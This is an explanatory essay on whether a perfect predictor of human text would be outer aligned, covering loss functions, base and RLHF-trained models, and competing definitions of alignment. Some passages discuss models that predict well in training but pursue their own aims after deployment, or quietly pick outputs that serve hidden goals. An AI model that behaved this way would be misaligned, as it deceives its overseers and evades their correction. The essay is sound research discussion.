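# Whether a perfect predictor of human-written text would be outer aligned

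## How text predictors are trained and what outer alignment asks

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Developers train it, as a neural network, on a very large collection of web pages, books, news articles, forum posts and computer code, most of it written by people. The trained model can continue almost any text plausibly, and developers build chat assistants such as ChatGPT from models of this kind.

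AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and some of its researchers have asked whether this first training target is a good one. A system that met the target exactly would be a perfect predictor, meaning that its probabilities for the next piece of text would equal those of the process that produced the text. Human writing contains mistakes, lies, manipulative authors and stories about machines that turn on their makers, and a perfect predictor would reproduce each of these as often as it occurs. The training objective is *outer aligned* if the designers would still want such a predictor, and the question here is whether they would.

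### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. In the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon", the network has to predict "ferry" from "The", then "leaves" from "The ferry", and so on to the end. Each time, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the token that did come next would have received a somewhat higher probability. Nobody has to label anything, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a textbook, gives this as the reason why people call such training self-supervised.

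A model with only this training is a *base model*. To generate text, a user supplies some opening words, called the prompt. A program then draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, gets new probabilities for the longer text, and repeats. This process is called sampling. The program can instead take the most probable token every time, a setting users call "temperature zero", but the output may then look unlike anything a person would write. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) found in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that OpenAI's base model davinci tended to produce repetition and memorised passages at this setting.

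Conditioning a predictor means fixing a prompt and predicting what text would follow it, which differs from asking a question. Hubinger and colleagues gave an OpenAI model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The continuation opened with regret that no single solution exists, which is roughly how a real document with that title would go. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the continuation claimed to present a full solution and began to outline one. That model had some training beyond prediction, though davinci seemed to treat the bare title in much the same way. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the second result is a prediction of an article that *claims* to solve the problem, and nobody can tell from the text whether it is also the model's best attempt.

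### The loss, and where it is lowest

Training lowers a number called the loss. Language models usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over all predictions, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). A token given probability 1 adds nothing to the total, a token given 0.5 adds 0.69, and a token given 0.01 adds 4.61.

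Most contexts have no single right continuation. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses the opening "The food was", after which "delicious", "expensive" and "bland" are all reasonable. So write $p(w)$ for the probability with which token $w$ really follows a given context, and $q(w)$ for the probability that the model assigns to it. The expected loss in that context splits into two parts:

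$$-\sum_w p(w)\log q(w) \;=\; -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w) \;+\; \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows $p$ exactly. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between text and model, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* uses codes to motivate the loss. Cross-entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode text from $p$ with the code that would be ideal for $q$, and the divergence is how many of those bits are wasted by using a code designed for $q$ instead of $p$.

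No change to the model alters the entropy, so training can only reduce the divergence. The divergence is never negative, and a short argument shows why. For any positive $x$, $\log x \le x-1$, with equality only at $x=1$. Put $x = q(w)/p(w)$, multiply by $p(w)$ and add up over the tokens that can occur:

$$\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)} \;\le\; \sum_w q(w) - \sum_w p(w) \;\le\; 0$$

The left-hand side is the divergence with its sign reversed. It reaches zero only if $q(w)=p(w)$ for every token. The loss is therefore minimized if and only if the model's probabilities match those of the text in every context that occurs.

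As an invented example, suppose that 80% of the people who write "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra", which is correct, and 20% continue with "Sydney", which is incorrect. The table gives the loss, in nats, for models that put different probabilities on Canberra and the remaining probability on Sydney.

| Probability on Canberra | Loss when the writer put Canberra | Loss when the writer put Sydney | Average loss | Excess over the entropy |
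|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The model that matches the writers has a loss of 0.50, all of it entropy. The model that is 99% sure of the right answer has a loss of 0.93, which is worse than a model that only slightly favours Canberra. A model certain of the right answer does worst of all, because the truth of an answer affects the loss only through how often people write it.

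The 80% figure holds only for this context. If the preceding page reads like a geography textbook, far more than 80% of authors will write Canberra, and the best prediction will give Canberra a correspondingly higher probability. The output also depends on how one draws text from the model. Sampling from the matched model yields Sydney one time in five, whereas always taking the most likely token yields Canberra every time.

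For real text, nobody knows $p$, so nobody knows the entropy. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that we can't tell from the loss on a given word how much is unavoidable and how much is the model's shortfall; we would have to ask people. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) estimates the entropy as the lowest loss reached by any model in its comparison, about 0.71 bits per byte of text. That figure includes the best model's own divergence, so it is an upper bound, and the true entropy is lower by an unknown amount. Experiments on existing models therefore test imperfect predictors.

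### From base model to assistant

A question typed into a base model may bring an answer. It may also bring four more questions, if the text so far looks like an exam paper. Companies that sell assistants therefore train the base model further. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the recipe that OpenAI applied to its base model GPT-3, with a team of 40 contractors:

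1. The contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer.
3. The researchers adjusted the language model by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, so that its outputs scored highly with the reward model. This took another 31,000 prompts.

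Contractors preferred the outputs of a retrained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where the output should only use information from the supplied text, the retrained models added information that wasn't there 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The first step still trains the model to predict text, but only a small and carefully chosen set. Reinforcement learning then trains it to get a high score from the reward model, and there is no reason to expect its probabilities afterward to match those of human writing at large. Ouyang and colleagues mixed some of the original prediction training back in because the model otherwise did worse on standard language tests. Developers have since moved further from pure prediction. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment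 researcher at Anthropic, discusses the reinforcement-learning environments now used for production models and what can go wrong in them.

A conclusion about perfect prediction applies to the base model's objective and does not carry over directly to the assistant that customers use. It still matters because the assistant begins as a base model, and because some researchers would like to use predictors more or less as they are. *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes having a powerful predictor predict the work of human researchers and then reading the results.

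### Outer and inner alignment

The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper is about trained models that themselves search through possible plans or outputs for those that score well by some internal standard. It calls such a model a mesa-optimizer and its internal standard the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the loss function, but they don't choose the mesa-objective, which is whatever training happened to produce. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between what the programmers intend and the loss function they wrote, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between that loss function and the mesa-objective.

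Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. In every training maze, the doors are red. The agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may go to a blue door, or it may go to the red objects because it has learned to seek red things. The second outcome is an inner failure, since the reward was for reaching doors. On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger stressed why this is hard to catch, using a similar maze with a green arrow at the exit. As long as the arrow and the exit are in the same place, an agent that seeks the arrow behaves just like one that seeks the exit.

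A small change to the maze example turns it into an outer alignment failure. Suppose the programmers wanted the agent to leave the building, but some of the doors open onto cupboards. An agent that faithfully pursues its reward will sometimes end up in a cupboard, because the reward doesn't match what the programmers wanted.

In a text predictor, an inner failure would be a system that predicts well throughout training but has some other goal, and stops predicting once that serves the goal. The Canberra example looks like an outer failure, at least if the designers wanted to know the capital of Australia, because the model that says "Sydney" a fifth of the time is doing exactly what the loss rewards.

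Asking about a *perfect* predictor assumes that the inner alignment problem is solved. That is a big assumption, though perhaps a smaller one for prediction than for other objectives. Hubinger wrote in 2025 that training on a purely predictive loss should produce a predictor rather than an agent, and that experience with larger models had so far supported this. His personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe from scaling up such training alone was 1–5%, down from 5–10% two years earlier.

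The terms have also changed meaning. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote to the 2023 paper that the original definitions do not really apply to predictors, which need not contain a mesa-optimizer. They use "outer alignment" for the problem of using a predictor safely once one has it. Some of the disagreement below comes from this inconsistent usage.

### Four answers

Lukas Finnveden argues in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* that many prediction tasks are outer aligned, because a model that always gives the best prediction has no freedom to work against anyone. Ouyang and colleagues disagree. They call the objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that the answer depends on the prompt and the data, since the same predictor can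 be led to predict a careful human researcher or a hostile AI. Others, including Alex Turner and a commenter on Finnveden's essay, think the question is badly posed. Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* that a loss function is a tool for shaping a network and doesn't need to express what its designers want. The commenter argues that "prediction" is not a definite objective until someone specifies the prior probabilities it starts from.

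The yes and no answers conflict less than they appear to, because they apply different standards. Ouyang and colleagues judge a model by whether it helps its user, and a model that names Sydney one time in five fails to do so. Finnveden's argument is about whether a model schemes against its user, which this model has not done.

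## What a perfect predictor of human text would be

The model that gave Canberra 80% counted as perfect because the example specified how often people write each answer. Real text comes without such figures. A developer has only a finite set of documents, and "predicting it perfectly" could mean at least three things: memorising the documents, matching the process that produced them, or always naming the next word correctly.

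### Memorising, matching and always being right

A memoriser is a system that has stored every document in its corpus. If the corpus contains a billion distinct documents, the memoriser only has to identify which one it is reading. A sentence or two is usually enough, after which it gives every remaining token a probability of 1. Its average loss over a whole document is the natural logarithm of a billion, or about 21 nats. At 0.71 bits per byte, the lowest rate any model reached in the 2025 comparison, the loss on a 5,000-byte document is about 2,500 nats. No predictor can beat the memoriser on its own corpus, but the memoriser can't predict documents outside it.

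The other two meanings differ in a case like a coin toss. Suppose a report of a cricket match reads "The captains walked out, the coin went up, and it landed on", and nothing earlier reveals the result. In half of all such reports, the next word is "heads". A perfect predictor matches that share, so it assigns "heads" a probability of 50% and has a loss of 0.69 nats whichever way the coin fell. An oracle, a system that always names the actual next word, has zero loss, but it would need information about how this particular coin landed, which the earlier text doesn't contain.

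| System | Toss in a report from the corpus | Toss in a new report | Toss in an opening that a user invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | Names the recorded result | No defined output | No defined output |
| Perfect predictor | 50% heads | 50% heads | 50% heads |
| Oracle | Names the recorded result | Names the actual result | No defined output, since nothing came next |

The process's own probabilities depend on what information is given. The coin had landed before the reporter sat down to write, so given every fact about the world, the probability of "heads" was already 0 or 1. The probabilities that matter here are those given only the preceding text. Of all the reports the process might have produced with this opening, half continue with "heads", so its probability is 1/2.

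Finnveden raises the choice between the oracle and the best set of probabilities in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*. He considers tasks whose answers eventually become known, and doubts that the choice matters much. It does matter for language models, because people mostly use them on openings that nobody has continued, and an oracle is not defined for those.

### Prompts outside the distribution

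A perfect predictor can run into the same trouble. Write $\pi(c)$ for the probability that the process produces a context $c$, and $p_c$ and $q_c$ for the true probabilities and the model's probabilities of each token after it. The expected loss over a whole document is then

$$L(q) = \sum_c \pi(c)\,\big[\,H(p_c) + D(p_c \,\|\, q_c)\,\big]$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $D$ the KL divergence. If the process never produces $c$, then $\pi(c)=0$ and the whole bracket drops out. The model can put any probabilities there at no cost. Nor is there a right answer for it to miss, because $p_c(w)$ is the probability of $c$ followed by $w$, divided by the probability of $c$, and that is now zero divided by zero. Two systems could both have the lowest possible loss while one answers such a prompt with a recipe and the other with a threat. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that if all we know about a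 model is that it trained on prediction, there is nothing we can safely do with it.

We have to specify the process, because that determines how many prompts fall into this gap. Nearly every prompt does if the process is the corpus itself, but hardly any do if it is everything people might have written, since almost any string has some tiny chance of being typed by someone.

The correct prediction is easy to define for some kinds of data. If a person labels photographs, the right label for a new photograph is whatever that person would have given it. Finnveden points out that web text has no such fixed person. Given the prompt "Hi I'm Lukas and…", GPT-3 has to infer what sort of source would introduce itself as Lukas, and what that implies about the rest of the world. The alternative would be to predict what a randomly chosen human would type next if they found that they had just typed those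 words, which would be a very odd thing to predict. The definition therefore has to cover whole texts, including prompts, and Finnveden considers three possible definitions.

One way to define correct predictions is to condition a universal prior on the finite corpus and count whatever it then predicts as correct. A universal prior gives some probability to every computable explanation of the data, and more to the simpler ones. Simplicity is relative to a programming language (Finnveden suggests Python as one possibility), so the target partly depends on that choice. Finnveden's more serious objection is that if universal priors are dangerous in themselves, an argument he accepts, almost no training objective would count as outer aligned under this definition. The definition would then be useless for telling good objectives from bad ones.

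Another option is to define the correct continuation as the one humans would give if they became really good at predicting the training text. This keeps the target recognisably human. But we ask about perfect prediction to learn what happens as systems go far beyond human performance, and this standard doesn't define a correct continuation at that level. Finnveden mentions a proposal by Paul Christiano for extending human judgement to such cases, and adds that becoming confident in it would require solving many alignment problems.

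The definition he likes best uses possible histories. It starts with every way quantum randomness could have played out since some past moment, such as the formation of the Earth or the beginning of the internet, with each history weighted by its quantum-mechanical probability. It then excludes the histories that did not, in 2020, contain a model with GPT-3's architecture and training data. In most of the remaining histories, the researchers also have some text that they kept out of training, and the target is the distribution of that text. Because the training data record so much about our world, the remaining histories closely resemble it and differ in minor details.

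Finnveden calls this contrived. He also worries about prompts that would have been wildly improbable in 2020, such as a question containing the correct factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. Almost no possible history contains such a text, and those that do may be very strange, so the predictor would continue the prompt as though it came from one of them. He is unsure whether this is a problem.

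The choice of definition affects how much a perfect predictor has to get right. Suppose a paper reports the boiling point of a compound that nobody has yet made. Under the measure over histories, the predictor must favour the correct number, because the compound boils at the same temperature in every possible history and competent chemists in all of them would write that number down. Under the standard of human generalisation, it only has to give a good chemist's estimate. Under either definition, it would give a coin toss a 50% chance of landing heads.

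### The camera

"Text that people wrote" is still a loose description of what goes into a corpus. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example from an ARC report about a diamond in a vault. A system trained to predict what a security camera will show need not distinguish a safe diamond from a stolen one if the thief has put up a screen with a picture of the diamond on it. For a language model, the camera is the whole process that produced the training data. People write about some of what happens, some of that writing reaches the internet, a program collects part of it, filters discard some of what was collected, and a tokenizer splits up the rest. A perfect predictor matches the output of this process, which can be quite different from what people think.

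Suppose that a filter removes half of the pages that name Sydney as Australia's capital and keeps all the others. The correct probability of Canberra rises from 80% to 89%, though nobody has changed their mind. Similar filters are in use. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained networks on a web collection whose makers had selected pages for quality by comparing them with a model trained on Wikipedia. A perfect predictor of that collection would presumably write more like an encyclopaedia than the web does.

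Writers also choose their own topics, and *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) observes that people tend to write about what they know. A model that predicts the typical answer will therefore discuss water like a hydrologist and insects like an entomologist. For the same reason, it will discuss astrology like an astrologer. A survey of the whole population would give different answers on all three topics.

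Because the predictor models text as it was collected, a prompt can specify what appears in the text but not facts about the world. Someone who wants an article from the *New York Times* can put the newspaper's name at the top, but the model will predict pages that carry that name, including imitations. Training data that included web addresses would narrow this down, but Hubinger and colleagues note that an address is also an observation, which someone could fake or mislabel.

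What a predictor infers from a prompt depends on what other information it has. Their example is a prompt stating that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model with the further information that he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

They doubt that a capable language model could get by with modelling one author at a time, because what people write depends on what is going on around them. They expect real systems to represent an author's immediate surroundings in detail and distant events only roughly, since adding more detail improves accuracy less and less. A perfect predictor cannot approximate in this way. If a distant event changes the probability of the next word by a thousandth of a percent, the predictor's probability for that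 word must change by the same amount.

### Predicting people and being them

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it, so the training objective does not limit a system to the abilities of the people who wrote the text.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is text that states a hard problem before its answer. He supposes that somewhere on the internet there is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. The list was easy to make, since its author could pick 1,009 and 2,003, multiply them, and write 2,021,027 in front. The predictor is given 2,021,027 and has to output 1,009. For primes of several hundred digits, no publicly known method can do this on an ordinary computer in a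 reasonable time. He gives a similar example with hashes, which are codes that are easy to compute from a text but very hard to turn back into it. A page that lists each hash before its text is easy to produce but practically impossible to predict with limited computing power.

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a small version of the prime-number case. They wrote out a hundred million random pairs of primes below 100,000, each with its product, and trained one network to predict the lines forwards and an identical one to predict them backwards. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 17.64 nats per line in both directions, all of it from the random choice of primes. The forward network reached the ideal loss on the primes but had a further loss of 4.55 nats on the multiplication, for a total of 22.2. The backward network, which was given the product first, ended at about 30. Its loss on the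 larger prime was 8.41 nats, where a perfect predictor would have none. The product had given it less than one bit of information about that prime.

The gap is much smaller for ordinary English, where a network of the same size has a loss of 2.880 nats per token forwards and 2.902 backwards. Perfect predictors would show no gap, since the entropy of a text doesn't depend on the order in which it is read. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that a language model of reasonable size that solved the backward task for large primes would amount to an efficient factoring algorithm. If no such algorithm exists, nobody can build a perfect predictor of even this one kind of page.

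Stories and records can have the same structure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about the page of a murder mystery on which the detective names the killer. To predict the name, a reader has to work it out from the clues, but the author may have chosen the killer first and then invented the clues.

To study this in a controlled setting, they generated random strings of 32 bits, applied a simple rule to each, and trained a language model to predict the result from the string with some bits missing. The program that generated the data was very short. The model reached the best possible loss, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of missing bits, as it would if the model were trying every way of filling them in.

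Finzi and colleagues add that a predictor needs to learn more than the writer knew only when its computing power is limited. With unlimited computing power, a perfect predictor could be a short program that runs through every possible cause of the text and keeps those that fit. It would name the murderer and factor the number without anything like a detective's insight, so perfect prediction determines what a system can do but not how it does it.

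A model trained on human writing learns to predict human errors. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes they will make. She makes those mistakes when she plays the part, but this does not mean she is as error-prone as the person she plays.

In some of his other examples, the preceding text doesn't determine what comes next. He imagines someone making up nonsense words, "morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and a mind that has read the speaker's entire social media history and gives "mongo" a 20% probability in advance. A perfect predictor need not resemble such an astonishing mind. If nothing in the earlier text favours "mongo", the correct probability is tiny, just as the correct probability for the coin is a half. Earlier text determines the results section of a scientific paper more than it determines the nonsense words, but less than it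 determines the primes.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use such a case in the online supplement to their 2025 book. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes a model predicting the positions of Mars recorded in the astronomer Tycho Brahe's journal. Brahe only had to record what he saw. He never found the laws of planetary motion, but a model that used them would predict his journal better than one that didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language models trained on orbits have so far failed to apply Newton's mechanics. That failure is evidence about what models learn in training, but it doesn't affect the claim about the lowest possible loss.

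Replies to Yudkowsky's post on the forum LessWrong made the same distinction. He had called the claim that the training task is harder than being a human "naked mathematical truth". One critic answered that being a human has no upper limit either, since cleverer people do better at it. Another thought the argument invalid but agreed with its conclusion that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. These are good objections to using the post to forecast what a future model will learn, but they matter much less here because a perfect predictor has, by definition, the lowest possible loss.

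### Ability that the output does not display

Suppose a pupil who forgets to carry the one has written "27 + 35 = 52, 48 + 26 = 64, 39 + 14 =" on a page of homework. A perfect predictor will put most of its probability on 43, and a teacher who took this for the system's own arithmetic would mark it wrong. If prompted with the first entry of Yudkowsky's list, the same system would factor a number that no mathematician can.

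*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus published by the AI safety company Conjecture, calls the predicting rule the simulator and the characters in its output, such as the pupil who can't carry, simulacra. It compares the rule to physics, which governs the motion of people and rocks but is neither. Yudkowsky rejects the word "simulator", arguing that working out exactly who is speaking is harder than speaking as they do. Both descriptions of a perfect predictor must yield the same probabilities, so the dispute can only be about what goes on inside it.

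A perfect predictor's extra ability shows in its output only when the writer had an easier way to get the answer than the predictor does. Whoever made the list had the factors before the product, and Brahe could get his figures by looking at the sky. When no writer has an easier way, the most accurate prediction is that people will fail to answer. A page from 2020 that begins "The prime factors of RSA-2048 are" would most likely continue with a remark that nobody knows them, or with a joke, and a perfect predictor would continue it that way even if it could compute the factors.

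This makes the system hard to test from outside. Its essays would be as good as those of whoever seems to have written the prompt, so a prompt that implies an expert author would produce expert work, including an expert's blind spots. Asking for its best answer doesn't help, because people write that request too, and the system would predict a person's answer to it. Anyone who hopes that imitating humans will keep a system harmless is therefore relying on the characters it plays, and can't assume that the system itself has only human abilities.

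## What it would mean for the prediction objective to be outer aligned

Researchers who ask whether prediction is outer aligned have used at least four standards. The strictest requires the loss to rank models as their designers would. A weaker one requires only that every model with the lowest possible loss is trying to do what the designers want. People who work on text predictors often ask instead whether the model matches a distribution of text that is safe and useful for a stated purpose. The least demanding standard is that the best model should not be hostile.

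### Ranking models as the designers would

Christiano described the training objective as "a ranking over systems" in an interview that Turner quotes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. On a strict reading, this requires the loss to be lower for whichever of any two models the designers prefer. Hubinger has considered an even stricter condition, that the loss be an exact linear function of what the designers want, and thought it nearly impossible to meet.

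Prediction meets this standard only if accurate prediction is all the designers want. In the Canberra example, a model that gave the right answer a 99% probability had a higher loss than one that gave it 60%. Cross-entropy also doesn't measure how much a mistake would harm a reader, so the mismatch extends beyond false beliefs.

Suppose that in one context per million, writers put "milligrams" 99% of the time and "micrograms" 1% of the time, and one model reverses these probabilities. This error adds 4.5 nats to the loss in that context, or 0.0000045 nats averaged over all contexts. Another model gives a comma a probability of 51% instead of the correct 50% in one context out of twenty. That adds about 0.00001 nats on average, more than twice as much, so training favours the model that gets drug doses wrong. Designers who reject this ranking might still be content with a perfect predictor,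 which would rank above both models and make neither error.

### Judging only the best possible models

Hubinger's definition of "outer aligned at optimum" drops the ranking and keeps only the top. Let $L(M)$ be the loss of a model $M$, where $M$ can be any function from inputs to outputs. Then $L$ is outer aligned at optimum if

$$\text{for every } M^* \text{ with } L(M^*) = \min_M L(M),\quad M^* \text{ is trying to do what we want.}$$

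Hubinger considers the minimum of the loss, even though no real model reaches it, because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it. A loss that suits today's models may stop matching the designers' wishes as more capable models push it lower. If the loss is aligned at the optimum, the designers at least know that it matches their wishes there, although a model could still go wrong before reaching that point.

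The word "every" makes the definition demanding. Some models with the lowest possible loss answer prompts from outside the distribution with threats, and one such model is enough for the objective to fail the definition. Hubinger fixed this later in 2020 in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, which calls an objective outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. An agent is intent aligned if the best policy for its behavioural objective would avoid actions that people judge bad or dangerous. Its behavioural objective is roughly the goal that an observer would infer from what it does.

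A footnote explains that the model must have optimal loss on all the data it encounters. One reader objected that a memoriser would then qualify, because it has encountered only a finite number of documents. Hubinger replied that the condition covers every input the model is given, including after deployment. A system that has only stored its training corpus therefore fails the condition once a user types something new. The revised definition still requires a best answer to what the user typed, and for web text, defining one takes one of the contrived constructions that Finnveden considered.

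### The argument that an optimal predictor has no freedom

Finnveden was replying to Hubinger's view, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), that two of the proposals were unlikely to be outer aligned. The first, microscope AI, is to train a predictor and study its internals to extract what it has learned, without ever letting it act. The second, STEM AI, is to train a model purely on science, engineering and mathematics problems. For microscope AI, Hubinger cited Christiano's argument that perfect prediction might involve deceptive optimisation, and for STEM AI he expected the best possible models to have instrumental goals that put them at odds with humans.

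Finnveden first points out that imitation is also prediction, since a system that imitates a person predicts what the person would do and then does it. Anyone who rejects prediction as such must therefore reject imitation learning, including imitative amplification, a scheme that Hubinger had defended as outer aligned. Finnveden's main argument then runs as follows:

1. An optimal model has the lowest possible loss on every input it ever receives.
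2. To work against its users, a model must at some point give an output that serves its own ends in place of the best prediction.
3. That output has a higher loss than the best prediction.
4. So a model that works against its users is not optimal.

His example is a model that answers every STEM question correctly. It has no "wiggle room", because changing any answer would make that answer wrong.

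When text has many acceptable continuations, a perfect predictor only supplies their probabilities, and a separate program draws the tokens. The lowest loss fixes every probability in the contexts that occur, so the predictor can't adjust them there to serve some aim. If the model drew the tokens itself, it could pick whichever plausible reply best served that aim, and each reply would look like an ordinary draw.

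The argument requires the model to be exactly optimal. Suppose a harmful sentence has a true probability of one in a million in some context, and a model raises this to 10%. This raises the model's expected loss in that context by about 0.1 nats. If the model does this in one context per billion, its average loss rises by about 0.0000000001 nats, which is too little to notice when comparing losses such as 2.880 and 2.902. Finnveden accepts that it is very hard to tell whether a model is optimal, since a model with its own aims could predict well in training and testing and deviate only after deployment. His argument therefore concerns the objective and gives almost no assurance about a trained network that comes close to meeting it.

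The argument also relies on the assumption that the best prediction is harmless. That is reasonable when the prediction is a correct answer to a chemistry question. But the best prediction of human text is whatever people would have written, and the argument shows only that the model adds nothing of its own. If one in ten thousand continuations of a certain kind of prompt contains a passage meant to manipulate the reader, a million samples from a perfect predictor responding to such prompts will contain about a hundred. Whether the predictor is acceptable therefore depends on whether text drawn from the target distribution is acceptable for the prompts people will actually use. Finnveden makes one exception for predictions that can affect what they predict.

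A reader complained that the essay contained nothing new about prediction and was only a dispute over what to count as outer alignment. Finnveden agreed that he was mostly clarifying terminology. The clarification is still useful because it separates harm already in the text from harm a model would add.

### Judging the distribution by a purpose

If everything depends on the target distribution, outer alignment can be defined in terms of it. Johannes Treutlein, an alignment researcher, did this in 2022 for language models that would help with alignment research. He calls a model outer aligned if it faithfully represents some target distribution of text and that distribution is useful and safe for the purpose. He states that the term does not mean having goals aligned with human values. Hubinger and colleagues use the term similarly in *Conditioning Predictive Models*.

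A perfect predictor is aligned to the distribution by definition, so only its safety and usefulness are in question. These can vary with how the predictor is used. A historian studying how people wrote about race in the 1930s needs it to reproduce the prejudices of the period accurately, but people calling a medical helpline need advice without the period's medical errors.

Text can also be safe without being useful. Treutlein imagines prompting a model for text from a world where researchers have solved the alignment problem. The most probable such worlds may be ones where the problem turned out to be easy. In that case, the text would be an accurate prediction but wouldn't help anyone in a world where the problem is hard.

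In another of Treutlein's examples, a prompt is equally likely to begin a news report or a piece of fiction, and there are many plausible reports but only one plausible story. Sampling gives a report half the time, but a user who takes the most probable text always gets the story. The most probable text may therefore be unacceptable even when the distribution as a whole is acceptable.

Treutlein also separates outer from inner alignment differently than Finnveden does. A model's output on new prompts depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. Treutlein counts the choice of this bias as part of outer alignment, whereas Finnveden would class at least the dangerous cases as inner alignment failures. Two people who agree about every risk can therefore still disagree about whether prediction is outer aligned.

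### Settling for a model that is not hostile

One commenter on Finnveden's essay thought "alignment" was an odd word for what accurate prediction provides. In the commenter's view, an accurate predictor does not promote human values but could be "non-malign", which they took to be what careful people usually mean by AI alignment. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* similarly rejects the standard that people would happily give an AI almost any amount of power, and sets the goal of avoiding a takeover by misaligned systems.

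The no-freedom argument directly supports the claim that a perfect predictor meets this standard, apart from Finnveden's exception, because such a predictor never departs from the best prediction to gain influence. But meeting the standard doesn't make everything it writes harmless. Given the opening of a blackmail letter, it will continue with threats, and somebody could send the letter.

### Whether a predictor tries to do anything

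Hubinger's definition requires an optimal model to be "trying to do what we want". One commenter asked whether any notion of outer alignment applied to predictors in general, since it was unclear what "trying" could mean for them. Hubinger replied that he wasn't sure what the question was. Another asked why the definition needed the word "trying", since an optimal model would surely succeed at whatever it tried. Hubinger answered that he wanted to allow for benign failures. A perfect imitation of a group of helpful people would also make their mistakes, and he still wanted to call it aligned.

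That answer works when the people being imitated are trying to help the user. Most people who wrote web pages had no such user in mind, and some meant to harm their readers. When a perfect predictor names Sydney as the capital of Australia, it copies an honest mistake by someone who wasn't trying to help the user.

One could define "trying" by behaviour, as Hubinger's later version does. An observer would infer the model's goal from its outputs, ideally by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. A reviewer of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* found it far from clear what "perfect" would mean there. Inferring a predictor's goal is also difficult because the same output can fit more than one goal. If a model continues a swindler's letter, an observer could infer that it is trying to predict the letter or to swindle the recipient.

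The Conjecture essay distinguishes the predicting rule from its characters. On this account, GPT models don't seem to be agents overall, but a prompt can make them behave in goal-directed ways. If only the rule counts when judging intent alignment, the perfect predictor isn't trying to help or harm anyone. If the characters count, it is trying to do what we want on some prompts and not on others, so the requirement that *every* optimal model be intent aligned isn't met. Hubinger's definition doesn't specify which to count.

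### Swapped labels

Finnveden gave image classification as a clear example of an objective that is outer aligned at optimum. The best classifier always gives the true label, and he saw no reason for it to have goals that conflict with human interests. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied by asking whether the objective would still be outer aligned at optimum if someone changed the loss to require labelling dogs as cats and cats as dogs, or labelling humans as gorillas.

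If someone answers yes to both questions, their concept of outer alignment ignores what the designers want, and Shah considers it meaningless. If someone answers no to both, then by the same reasoning the original objective wasn't outer aligned either, because the original categories could also be improved. Shah said he would have no idea what someone meant if they answered yes to one question and no to the other.

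An exact counterpart in text is to swap "Canberra" and "Sydney" throughout a corpus and train a new model on the result. Swapping two labels leaves the set of probabilities, and therefore the entropy, unchanged. The best predictor of the altered corpus therefore has the same loss as before, 0.50 nats in the earlier example, but now names Sydney 80% of the time. Each predictor is perfect for its own corpus, and the loss does not favour the one that usually gives the correct answer.

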